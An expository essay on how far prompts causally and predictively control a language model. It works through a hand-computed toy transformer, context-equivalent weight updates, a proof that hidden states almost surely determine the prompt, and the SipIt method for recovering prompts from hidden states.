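# Hidden states as functions of the prompt, and how far prompts control a language model

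## Why prompting can look like an illusion, and two meanings of control

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The *prompt* is all the tokens the model receives before it starts to write. A question typed into a chatbot is usually only part of the prompt, because the company that runs the chatbot puts its own text first (the *system prompt*, which users rarely see), and the software may add search results or files. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, adding each token to the input for the next. The prompt and the reply so far make up the *context*.

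A language model computes probabilities for the next token from the tokens in its context, and one run of this computation is called a *forward pass*. The network works in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token position, thousands of numbers in a large model. This list is called a *hidden state* or *activation*. It is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The model computes each layer's hidden states from the previous layer's using another set of numbers, its *weights*. Training sets the weights beforehand, using enormous quantities of text, and a user's prompt doesn't change them.

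Most people who want a model to do something write a prompt and see what comes back. This may not amount to controlling the model, even though it looks like control.

### The doubt

Prompting can look like an illusion because the user thinks in words but the model computes with vectors. The program replaces each token with a list of numbers at the first step, and words return only at the end. Everything that determines the reply happens in between, in a space the user can't see or describe. So perhaps the prompt only accompanies the model's computation and doesn't control it. When a user writes "be brief" and gets a short answer, the user may be taking credit for a process that never used the word "brief" or any other word.

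This is a common doubt, and usually an informal one. The daily experience of prompting feeds it. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, report that many researchers frown on prompting as alchemy, partly because a string of experiments found that small and apparently meaningless changes to a prompt can change the output drastically. They give an imaginary case: a person sees a comma as meaningless, but in the training text a well-placed comma went with right answers to maths problems 80% of the time and a misplaced one only 40%. Someone who doesn't know about the comma will get good and bad answers and have no idea why. (Holtzman and Tan think the dismissal of prompting is a mistake.)

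*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more general scepticism about control. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec hold that outsiders cannot instruct or command a system. They can only "perturb" it, and the system's own organisation determines the effect. Watson and Brezovec are writing about politics and public debate, not neural networks, but their idea could easily be applied to prompts.

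The complaint that prompting is an illusion combines two claims. One is that the words in a prompt have no effect on the output, and the other is that they have an effect but nobody knows what it is. Imagine a studio mixing desk with a few hundred unlabeled sliders. The first claim is like saying that the cable to the loudspeakers is disconnected, so any match between the sliders' positions and the sound in the room is coincidence. The second is like saying that each slider changes the sound, but nobody knows how because the labels are missing. These are separate problems, since reconnecting the cable would not show what each slider does.

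### Causal control: is the cable in?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed the interventionist account of causation in separate books in the early 2000s. On this account, X causes Y if setting X differently, with everything else left alone, would change Y. To test whether a slider affects the sound, we have to move it ourselves, because a hidden operator might be moving both when they go up and down together. X can still be a cause of Y if some changes to X make no difference to Y.

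The test for a language model is to change the prompt while keeping the weights and arithmetic fixed, then run the forward pass again. If the hidden states or the output change, the prompt has *causal control* over them. Only the context varies between runs, so any difference in the hidden states must come from it. In a model small enough to compute by hand, one can follow this layer by layer. After the forward pass, most chatbots draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to several replies, and changing the prompt changes their odds. *Greedy decoding* removes this randomness by always choosing the most probable token.

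The vectors are an intermediate step in the causal chain from prompt to output, so their effect on the output doesn't rule out the prompt's. Similarly, a slider can control a loudspeaker by changing a voltage. Holtzman and Tan make a related point about research methods. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts, alter weights or freeze activations and observe how behaviour changes. Researchers who use prompting alter the input and also observe behaviour. Holtzman and Tan argue that both methods are causal interventions at different levels of the same system. As a claim about causation, this seems plainly right.

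A similar argument appears in the debate about free will. Sceptics hold that people don't control their choices, because a physical system evolving under the laws of nature does everything. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) instead holds that an agent controls an action when the agent's intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, are the difference-making causes of it. List points out that without such states, we would have to explain people as physicists explain drifting air molecules, which is not how economics, history or the law proceeds. List asks whether an AI system could control its own actions, not whether a user controls the system. But if intentions can make a difference to what people do even though neurons carry it out, it is hard to see why computing with vectors would stop a prompt from making a difference to a model's output.

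We can still ask which description of the cause fits the effect best. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) calls this fit *proportionality*: changes in the cause should line up with changes in the effect, and the description of the cause should leave out irrelevant detail. Suppose thousands of slightly different hidden states would all have led to a reply in French. Then "the prompt asked for French" fits the effect better than the exact list of numbers in the hidden state, even though that list is accurate. In other cases, a description of something in the vectors will fit better than the words of the prompt.

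Causal control doesn't require much, though. Even a typing error that scrambles the reply is an example. A comma that changes the answer is also one of its causes, so the brittleness of prompts is not evidence that prompts do nothing. Causal control may also belong to someone other than the user, because the whole context fixes the hidden states, and the user may have written only a small fraction of it, after a long system prompt from the developer. Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and this matters in practice for prompts.

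### Predictive control: are there labels?

Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, contains a more demanding idea of control. On his account, a controller can drive a thing into whichever of its normal states the controller wants. Someone who moves sliders at random changes the sound, but gets the sound they want only by luck. In a later lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), Dennett says that "causation and control are not the same thing", and gives remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but can't change it after letting go, while a drone pilot keeps seeing where the drone goes and correcting its course.

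A mathematical paper about devices that observe and predict, *Physical limits of inference* (2007), draws the same line in symbols. A device has a setting, X, and a conclusion, Y. Take some quantity Γ outside the device, a yes-or-no question f about Γ, and an answer b. The device *semi-controls* Γ if for every such question and either answer there is a setting x that forces that answer:

X = x ⇒ f(Γ) = b

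It *controls* Γ if there is always a setting that also makes the device's own conclusion correct:

X = x ⇒ Y = f(Γ) = b

Control differs from semi-control only in the Y. Semi-control leaves open whether the device "knows" which setting forces which state. For example, an unlabelled desk that can make any desired sound gives semi-control of the sound, and labels would supply the Y.

Applied to language models, *predictive control* means that a person can choose a prompt for a wanted result, knowing in advance that the prompt will probably produce it. The result is only probable because the model's output is partly random and no real means of control works every time. Chin and colleagues similarly define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes results that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise, and results that depend on luck, such as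 a lottery win. A user who asks for English from a model that was already going to answer in English has therefore not shown any control, and a user who gets the wanted poem only on the fortieth attempt has shown little.

None of this requires knowing what the vectors mean. Holtzman and Tan compare it to plant breeding, where breeders worked out systematic ways to get the traits they wanted from crops long before anyone understood the genetics. The doubt rests on an inference from "nobody can read the mechanism" to "nobody can foresee the effects", but the second claim needs its own evidence. It might be correct for some prompts and badly wrong for others.

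In practice, people mostly prompt in a loop, writing a prompt, reading the answer, and rewriting the prompt. Chin and colleagues describe control loops in general as sensing, deciding and intervening repeatedly until the goal is met. They also use this description to answer Watson and Brezovec, who recommend observing a system and shaping its conditions instead of commanding it. Chin and colleagues think this comes very close to control under another name, and that without the word "control" we can no longer distinguish cases where steering works from cases where it doesn't. A person can get the right sound from an unlabelled mixing desk by adjusting it for an hour, without being able to predict what each change will do. They end up with settings that are useful only to the extent that they work again tomorrow with another band.

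### What turns a cause into a usable handle

Woodward's 2009 paper on biology names two more properties that bear on that. *Stability* concerns whether a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. Calcott (2017), a philosopher of biology, describes *specificity* as the degree to which a cause has fine-grained control over its effects, and Woodward connects it with the ideal of one cause for one effect. The power switch on a mixing desk is very stable but hardly specific, because it only turns the sound on or off. A slider that sets the singer's volume in one song and the pitch of the drums in the next may allow fine adjustment each time, but it is unstable.

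Prompts also vary in stability and specificity. The well-known phrase "Let's think step by step" leads a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which often improves the answer. Its effect is stable, since Holtzman and Tan report that this kind of prompting has worked across families of models, once the models are large enough. Its specificity is low, because the phrase sets off reasoning but doesn't select the conclusion. The magic comma is much less stable, because it might stop working in the next sentence.

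Holtzman and Tan attribute the brittleness to models having to infer a lot from small cues when they have little context. If they are right, prompts with more context should be less brittle. They argue this in a position paper, using examples and the history of the field, and don't measure it. They also note that instruction-tuning, further training meant to make models follow instructions, made models less sensitive to small changes in wording but also measurably less flexible.

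A distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske helps explain why a prompt has the effect it does. A *triggering cause* makes something happen now, while a *structuring cause* explains why the trigger has that particular effect. When a visitor presses a button and a bell rings, the press is the triggering cause. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, because it is the reason the press rings a bell instead of opening the garage. For a language model, the prompt is the triggering cause and training is the structuring cause.

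Holtzman and Tan recount a finding by McCoy and colleagues that shows how much a prompt's effect depends on training. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The model could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the common ones on the internet, but did drastically worse with other shifts. To a person, a request involving a shift of 13 and one involving a shift of 8 differ only in the number, but training had made the model much better at responding to the first. Even a very skilled prompt writer therefore relies on responses that were shaped by training and that further training can change. This limits the writer's control but doesn't make it illusory, just as a sound engineer still controls a mixing desk that someone else built.

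### Four questions

A claim that somebody controls a model by prompting it breaks up into four questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Does the prompt make a difference? Change the prompt, hold the rest fixed, and compare hidden states or outputs. One pair of prompts with different results is enough for a yes. A pair with the same result is not enough for a no, because some other change might have mattered.

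2. Does a prompt for the wanted result exist? John McCarthy (1988), in a draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI*, explains "can" in just this sense. One automaton can put another into a certain state if some sequence of signals would do it, even if the first automaton never sends that sequence. He adds that determinism doesn't make such talk empty. A robot with a ceiling and a step ladder to paint had better conclude that it can paint them in either order, and then start with the ceiling so as to keep the paint off its feet. With tokens in place of signals, a result is *reachable* if at least one prompt produces it, whether or not anyone can find that prompt. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so a failed search doesn't show that a result is unreachable.

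3. Can someone foresee the prompt's effect? The forecast has to come before the run. People are good at explaining an output once they have seen it, and such explanations count for little.

4. Does the effect hold up? This is *reliability*, how often a prompt brings about its intended result across runs, inputs and surrounding text. It comes as a rate, and the rate that will do depends on the use. Chin and colleagues leave that threshold to whoever sets the goal, and mention engineers who ask for a piece of equipment to be within its operating conditions 95% of the time.

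The answers can differ. A computer search might find a string of gibberish that makes a model produce a chosen word every time, even though nobody could guess that word by reading the string. Anyone can understand a plain request for a reply under a hundred words, but the model may still exceed the limit.

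## A model small enough to compute by hand

In a small enough model, anyone can work out by hand whether a prompt changes the hidden states, because computing them takes only arithmetic. The small model follows the same rule as the large ones. Nearly all chatbots use one design, the *transformer*, and *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) writes out every step of it in an appendix. The version below follows that appendix in simpler notation.

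### The recursion

Let h(l, t) be the hidden state at layer l for the token at position t. Layer 0 comes from two lookup tables. One has a vector for each token in the vocabulary (the token's *embedding*) and the other has a vector for each position in the text. The model adds the two:

h(0, t) = E(token t) + P(t)

Each later layer computes its states from the layer below, using the same position and the earlier ones:

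h(l, t) = F[h(l−1, 1), h(l−1, 2), …, h(l−1, t)]

F stands for the arithmetic of layer l, with that layer's own weights. It starts with *attention*, the only step that moves information between positions. From the state at each position, the model computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To get a score for positions t and j, it multiplies the query at t by the key at j, number by number, and adds up the products. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The output of attention at position t is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. A small network, the *multi-layer perceptron* or MLP, then works on each position separately. The model adds the output of each of these two steps to that step's input (a *skip connection*), so a state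 keeps much of its earlier content.

The list inside F stops at position t because of the *causal mask*. Before the softmax, the model replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get zero weight in the average.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the last position by one more weight matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The states at earlier positions affect the prediction only through what they contributed to the state at the last position.

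The tokens determine every hidden state, which we can show by induction on the layers. At layer 0, the state at position t depends only on token t and the number t. Suppose every state at layer l−1 is a function of the tokens up to its own position. The model computes h(l, t) from the states at positions 1 to t in that layer, which depend only on tokens 1 to t, so h(l, t) does too. The same argument applies to every layer and then to the output probabilities. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, state that in GPT-2, a small open model from OpenAI, the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position.

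"Function" has its ordinary mathematical meaning here, that the same tokens always give the same vector.

### "Formal greet" and "casual greet"

The toy model has one layer and no MLP, and its hidden states are pairs of numbers. Its embeddings are (1, 0) for "formal", (−1, 0) for "casual" and (0, 1) for "greet". All position vectors are zero. The query and key weights are also zero, so every pair of positions gets the score 0 and attention takes a plain average of the embeddings up to the current position. The model then adds the current token's embedding to that average.

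For the prompt "formal greet", the calculation at the second position is:

average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

(0.5, 0.5) + (0, 1) = (0.5, 1.5)

With "casual" in place of "formal", the average is (−0.5, 0.5) and the state is (−0.5, 1.5).

The model can answer "Hello" or "Hey". The score of "Hello" is twice the first coordinate of the last state, and the score of "Hey" is the negative of that. So the prompt "formal greet" gives the scores 1 and −1, and the softmax gives "Hello" a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹), which is 0.881. "Casual greet" reverses the scores, and the probability of "Hello" drops to 0.119.

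| Prompt | State at the last position | Scores of "Hello" and "Hey" | Probability of "Hello" |
|---|---|---|---|
| formal greet | (0.5, 1.5) | 1, −1 | 0.881 |
| casual greet | (−0.5, 1.5) | −1, 1 | 0.119 |
| greet | (0, 2) | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| greet formal | (1.5, 0.5) | 3, −3 | 0.998 |
| greet casual | (−1.5, 0.5) | −3, 3 | 0.002 |

This is causal control: only one word changed, and both the hidden state and the output probabilities came out different.

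When "greet" comes first, the causal mask lets it average only its own embedding, so its state is (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 2), whether it is followed by "formal", "casual" or nothing. Without the mask, its state would be (0.5, 1.5) before "formal" and (−0.5, 1.5) before "casual". A later word can't change an earlier state, but it still affects the answer, because the answer comes from the last position.

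A chatbot's system prompt usually comes before the user's message, so the user's words don't affect the hidden states at the system prompt's positions. The user's words do affect the states at their own positions and at every later position, including the ones that produce the reply.

### Adding chance

Most chatbots draw their answers at random. The toy model can do the same using a number u that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It answers "Hello" if u is below the probability of "Hello", and "Hey" otherwise.

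With u = 0.5, "formal greet" gives "Hello" and "casual greet" gives "Hey", so swapping the word changes the answer. Both prompts give "Hey" with u = 0.95 and "Hello" with u = 0.05. The swap changes the answer whenever u lies between 0.119 and 0.881, which happens in 76% of draws. The hidden states differ between the two prompts whatever the value of u, because the model computes them before the draw. The answer is a function of both the prompt and the random number u.

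This makes casual experiments with prompts hard to interpret. Someone who runs "formal greet" twice, with a fresh random number each time, will get two different answers 21% of the time, although the prompt hasn't changed at all. Someone who runs each prompt once will get the same answer from both 21% of the time, although the prompts pull strongly in opposite directions. To find out what the prompt does, one has to hold the random number fixed, run each prompt many times and compare the rates, or look at the probabilities directly. (Greedy decoding avoids the problem by always giving "Hello" for the formal prompt and "Hey" for the casual one.)

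*Tyler* (2026), a paper on a reasoning method for language models, describes the model as then appending the chosen word's embedding to its input. Suppose the embedding of "Hello" is (1, 1) and that of "Hey" is (−1, 1). If the prompt was "formal greet" and the first draw gave "Hello", the state at the third position is (1.67, 1.67) and the next word is "Hello" with a probability of 0.999. If an unlucky first draw gave "Hey", the state is (−1, 1.67) and the probability of "Hello" is 0.018. The first random draw has reversed the odds for the rest of the reply, even though "formal" is still in the context.

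So the prompt and the words already drawn, which together make up the context, determine the hidden states at the positions of the reply. The whole reply is a function of the prompt and the list of random numbers used to draw its words.

### A word that acts like a change of weights

In the toy model, changing the prompt can have exactly the same effect as changing the weights. This answers someone who accepts the argument so far but still thinks that the weights have the real control over a model and that a prompt only supplies the input.

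If "formal greet" is shortened to "greet", the state is (0, 2), both scores are 0, and the model is equally likely to answer "Hello" or "Hey". Putting "formal" back would restore the scores to 1 and −1, but so would changing the output weights. These weights have one row for each answer, (2, 0) for "Hello" and (−2, 0) for "Hey". Adding (0, 0.5) to the first row and (0, −0.5) to the second makes the score of "Hello" 2 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the score of "Hey" −1.

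Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that such a trade exists quite generally. Let a be the vector that comes out of the attention step when some piece of the context is missing, let δ be the difference that this piece makes to the vector, and let W be the first weight matrix that the vector meets next. Then the model can do without the missing piece if W changes by

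ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

In the toy model, a is (0, 2), δ is (0.5, −0.5), Wδ is (1, −1) and ‖a‖², the squared length of a, is 4. The formula therefore gives ΔW the rows (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). Multiplying ΔW by a cancels the ‖a‖² and leaves Wδ, so applying the changed weights to a gives the same result as applying the old weights to a + δ. The change has *rank one*, which means every row is a multiple of a single row.

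The theorem requires a to be nonzero. If we add a token "blank" with the embedding (0, 0) to the toy model, "formal blank" gives the scores 1 and −1. Without "formal", the state is (0, 0), and every weight matrix maps it to the scores 0 and 0, so no change of weights can reproduce the effect of "formal".

Many different weight changes usually produce the same scores. Here, the first coordinate of (0, 2) is zero, so the first column of ΔW could contain any numbers without affecting the scores. The formula gives the change whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. This change does not alter the weights' effect on any vector perpendicular to a.

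In a full transformer layer, the context's effect passes through the MLP and also around it, along the skip connection, so changing W is not enough. Dherin and colleagues show that δ must also be added to the layer's last *bias*, a constant vector added to the layer's result, and that making both changes layer by layer reproduces the output of a whole stack. They checked the formulas on a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. Each layer's output with the context matched its output with the changes and no context to about one part in a million.

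Current models often lack these biases, so Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, worked out formulas for the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Falcon and other models. In one test, they prompted Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, to give a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, changed the weights according to their formulas, and compared the model's token choices with those of the original model given the prompt. With 32-bit numbers, all the choices matched. With the coarser 16-bit numbers common in practice, the basic formula matched on 87.5% of tokens, because it divides by numbers that can be very close to zero. A more stable formula matched on all of them. The method also worked when the context included an image.

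But Goldwaser and colleagues had to compute a new set of weights for every token of the forecast. The toy model shows why. After "formal", the query word "casual" gives the state (−1, 0) and the scores −2 and 2. Without "formal", the state is (−2, 0) and the scores are −4 and 4. The change that worked for "greet" doesn't help here, since it only affects the second column of the weights and the second coordinate is now zero. "Casual" needs a change with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0) instead. The query word "formal" needs no change, because "formal formal" and "formal" both end in the state (2, 0). No single change to the four output weights works for all three words, because (−2, 0) is the negative of (2, 0), and any change that corrects the scores for "casual" also alters the scores for "formal".

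In the toy model, a fixed update can still be exact if it also adds a constant to each score, because the attention shares never depend on the query word. In real models they do depend on it, and Dherin and colleagues take their result to suggest that in general no single fixed update represents a context exactly. Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, use an approximation instead, fitting one reusable weight change to the exact changes for a collection of representative examples by minimising the squared error.

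A more ambitious reading treats the identity as evidence that a model learns from its prompt much as it learns in training. If a user keeps adding "formal" in front of "greet", the largest entry in the equivalent weight change is 0.5 for one "formal", 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three, so each repetition adds less than the one before. Dherin and colleagues show that one can always write such a sequence as steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. They concede that this is partly just algebra, since any sequence of additions to a matrix can take that form. They also compared the implicit changes with real training on the same examples, and found that the two reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in closely aligned directions. This result is more informative than the algebra, but the task was fitting straight lines, so it is only weak evidence about prompts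 in English.

The modest reading is enough for the question of causal control. The computer never actually changes the weights, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit". But the identity shows that, at a given token, a piece of context can have the same effect on the output as an edit to the weights. Anyone who accepts that editing the weights controls the output should therefore accept that the prompt also has a causal effect on it. The identity doesn't show that this effect is useful, because it holds for any prompt, even when the weights are untrained. A line of random letters has an equivalent weight change, just as "formal" does.

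### The conditions

The claim that the tokens fix the hidden states holds under four conditions:

- The weights stay the same. If the company replaces the model overnight, the same prompt can lead to different states in the morning.
- The arithmetic stays the same. Computers round their results, and on a busy server the rounding can vary with the other requests that the machine handles at the same time.
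- Nothing else goes in. In the model in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026), for example, vectors computed from an image come before the embeddings of the question. The hidden states are then a function of the text and the image together, and to test the effect of the text one has to keep the image fixed.
- Nobody edits the states from outside during the forward pass, as researchers do in *activation steering*, where they add a vector of their own to the hidden states.

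Some recent models look like exceptions to the third condition. In *latent reasoning*, a model works through intermediate steps without writing them out as text. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning about chess, describes one such method, Coconut. The model takes its final hidden state at one position and uses it directly as the input for the next, in place of the embedding of a chosen word. After several such steps, it goes back to producing ordinary text. The vectors it feeds back match no token in anyone's prompt, so it could seem that the text no longer determines what the model computes.

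It hasn't, because those vectors come from the prompt too. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the recursion for Coconut and a related method, CODI. If e(1), e(2) and so on are the vectors that the model feeds back, then

e(k+1) = g(last hidden state, computed from the prompt and e(1), …, e(k))

where g either passes the hidden state on unchanged or applies a function learned in training. The vector e(1) depends only on the prompt. The vector e(2) depends on the prompt and e(1), so it too depends only on the prompt, and so on for as many steps as the model takes.

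The toy model can also do this, taking its state after "formal greet", (0.5, 1.5), as a third input. The average of the three inputs is (0.5, 0.83), adding the third input gives (1, 2.33), and the probability of "Hello" rises from 0.881 to 0.982. After "casual greet", the same step gives (−1, 2.33), and the probability falls from 0.119 to 0.018. No word in the vocabulary has the embedding (0.5, 1.5), but changing one word of the prompt still changed the vector fed back in and everything computed from it.

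In one respect, the prompt controls such a model more tightly than an ordinary one. A model that reasons in text usually draws each token at random, and an unlucky draw can change the rest of the reasoning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the latent steps as deterministic, so nothing is random until the model returns to generating text. But the method in *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) samples its vectors at random, so its hidden states are a function of both the prompt and the draws, like those of an ordinary model partway through a reply.

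Latent reasoning may still make the result harder for a user to foresee. The intermediate steps are hidden, so the user has no written reasoning to read when the answer is wrong. The user loses information about what the prompt did, but the prompt's causal control is unchanged.

### A gap in the argument

The induction rules out other sources for the hidden states, but it doesn't show that changing the prompt changes them. We had to calculate the toy model's states to find that out, and some changes to the prompt leave the final state the same. If we add a word "polite" with the same embedding as "formal", (1, 0), then "polite greet" ends in the same state as "formal greet". The order of the earlier words can also make no difference. "Formal casual greet" and "casual formal greet" both end in (0, 1.33), because a plain average ignores order and the position vectors are all zero.

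Nikolaou and colleagues list shared embeddings as one way to build such a collision on purpose, and they prove that models with ordinary random starting weights and standard training almost surely have no such collisions. The proof needs more than the recursion, because a model whose weights and embeddings are all zero satisfies the recursion and all four conditions but computes the same hidden state for every prompt. Its hidden states are still a function of the tokens, though a constant one.

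## Recovering the exact prompt from hidden states

If large models had many collisions like those in the toy model, large parts of a prompt might not affect the hidden states, and the doubt about prompting would again have some support.

The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, from October 2025, rules out collisions for almost all settings of the weights. The map from prompts to last states is then *injective*, meaning that different prompts always give different last states. Collisions had seemed plausible because attention averages many vectors into one, and each layer also normalises its vectors, a rescaling step that gives many different vectors the same result. But these steps don't receive arbitrary vectors, because prompts consist of tokens from a finite list.

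### Why a collision has probability zero

Write r(s) for the last layer's state at the last position when the prompt is s. Developers start training from random weights. Suppose they draw these from a distribution with a density, such as the normal or the uniform distribution, which gives no single value a positive probability. They then train for any finite number of steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, the trained model satisfies

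s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

for all pairs of prompts up to the model's maximum length. The model also needs states of at least four numbers and at least one attention head (one copy of the attention step) in every layer, and modern models easily meet both conditions.

"Probability one" leaves room for exceptions, and the toy model is one of them. Its attention gives every position an equal share. Suppose it gave the share a to the first position, b to the second and the rest to the third, whatever the words. The final state of "formal casual greet" would then have the first coordinate a − b, and that of "casual formal greet" would have b − a. Their second coordinates would be equal, so the squared distance between the two states would be

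h(a, b) = 4(a − b)²

The states collide only if a = b. When a is plotted against b, these cases form a line, which has no area, so a point picked at random from the whole region has zero probability of landing on it. The toy model is on the line only because its query and key weights are all exactly zero, which a random draw would never produce.

In a real model, h depends on millions or billions of weights, so nobody can draw the places where it is zero. The proof shows that these places have no volume (they have *measure zero*), and it doesn't require finding them.

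The argument begins with the fact that h is *real-analytic*, meaning that near any setting of the weights, h equals a power series, which is like a polynomial but may have infinitely many terms. Sums, products and exponentials are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. A transformer combines these operations, so it is analytic too, provided that its MLPs use an analytic *activation function*, the function they apply to each number. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use one.

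An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Other functions can break this rule. The older activation function ReLU, for example, leaves positive numbers alone but turns every negative number into zero, so it is zero on half of the number line. It isn't analytic because its graph has a corner.

To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last states, even if a model with those weights would be useless for writing text. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, we can set all the weights in the layers to zero. The skip connections then carry the input through unchanged, so we only have to give the two last tokens, or the two last positions, different vectors. If the prompts differ only earlier, we can set one attention head so that the last position attends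 almost entirely to the first place where they differ. The last state then contains a copy of the token there.

This deals with one pair of prompts. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are only finitely many pairs, and the union of finitely many sets with zero volume also has zero volume.

The remaining concern is that training might move many different random starts into the exceptional set. A model with a single weight θ and the loss θ²/2 shows how. The gradient is θ, so a step of size η moves θ to (1 − η)θ. With η = 1, every interval of starts collapses to the single point zero, which has no length. With η = 0.5, the step halves every interval but doesn't collapse any. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, for the standard loss used to train language models, a step size between 0 and 1 prevents this kind of collapse, except possibly at a set of weights with measure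 zero. Their proof uses the factor by which a step stretches or shrinks a small volume of weights. This factor is also an analytic function, and they find a setting where it isn't zero. The result holds whichever training examples go into each step.

The theorem covers plain gradient descent, while developers usually train large models with more elaborate methods such as Adam. It also allows for deliberate exceptions. Someone could give two tokens the same embedding, or give two positions the same vector and tune the other weights to suppress any other sign of word order. Rounding is a less artificial exception. To save memory, many people run models with *quantized* weights, which are rounded to a small set of values. Rounding maps a whole range of weights to the same number, so a collision could have a positive probability.

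The proof also doesn't give a minimum distance between states. Two states that differ only in the fortieth decimal place satisfy the theorem, but the computers used for language models could not distinguish them.

### Billions of comparisons

Experiments can check whether the states of real prompts are far enough apart to distinguish in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, general web text and computer code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons for each model. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions in any model at any layer. The table gives the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in four of the models.

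| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest distance is a thousand times the threshold, and distances generally grow with depth. In GPT-2 and a small Gemma model, the smallest distance rose with prompt length at first and then levelled off, so longer prompts did not bring the states closer together. The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of Python code, most differing only by a few empty lines at the end.

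A random sample could easily miss a rare collision, so Nikolaou and colleagues next searched where one seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest to others, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one token at a time, and compared the resulting states. Gemma's large vocabulary gives over 34 billion pairs for each prompt and more than 343 billion in all. They again found no collision.

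Quantized models passed as well, although the theorem doesn't cover them. In Llama, Mistral and Phi, rounding the weights to 8 bits multiplied the smallest last-layer distance by 2.4 to 5.2, and rounding to 4 bits multiplied it by 1.5 to 2.1. A 70-billion-weight version of Llama, also at 4 bits, had a smallest last-layer distance of 3.975.

On real hardware, though, exact injectivity can't hold for all prompts. A state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 2 to the power of 65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last state. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to weights and states that are exact real numbers. Nothing in the tests suggests that anyone would come across such a pair by accident.

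### Reading the prompt back

If different prompts always produce different hidden states, it should be possible to recover a prompt from its hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this called SipIt, which requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer.

The toy model's three words, "formal", "casual" and "greet", are enough to show how it works. Suppose someone has intercepted the states (2, 0) and (0.5, 1.5) and wants to know the prompt. They first calculate the state that each word would give in first position:

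- "formal" gives (2, 0)
- "casual" gives (−2, 0)
- "greet" gives (0, 2)

Only "formal" matches the first intercepted state. They keep it and try each word in second position:

- "formal formal" gives (2, 0)
- "formal casual" gives (−1, 0)
- "formal greet" gives (0.5, 1.5)

The prompt was "formal greet". The causal mask makes it possible to recover the prompt one word at a time, because the first state doesn't depend on the second word, so the first word can be identified without guessing the rest. For a prompt of 20 tokens in GPT-2, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, this takes at most about a million tries. Trying whole prompts could take 50,000 to the power of 20 tries.

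SipIt can distinguish "formal casual greet" from "casual formal greet" because their first states differ, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), even though their last states are the same. The algorithm therefore uses more than the last state, which is all the theorem concerns. The theorem implies that the last state alone would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that to future work.

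To avoid trying most tokens, SipIt puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and uses gradient descent to bring the resulting state closer to the intercepted one. It then tries the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to that vector. On Llama-3.1-8B, it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token on average.

In the main test, SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. Each prompt had 20 tokens and took 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes. An earlier gradient method, HardPrompts, which Nikolaou and colleagues adapted to the task, recovered nothing. SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts in each of two models with 4-bit weights, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Errors in the states don't matter as long as they are less than half the distance between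 the two closest candidates.

The hidden states preserve a prompt exactly even when it makes no sense. Ten of the 100 prompts for GPT-2 Small were random strings of tokens. In another test with 100-token prompts, SipIt recovered random strings faster than ordinary text, taking 107 seconds on average compared with 129 for text from Wikipedia and 146 for text from GPT-2's training data.

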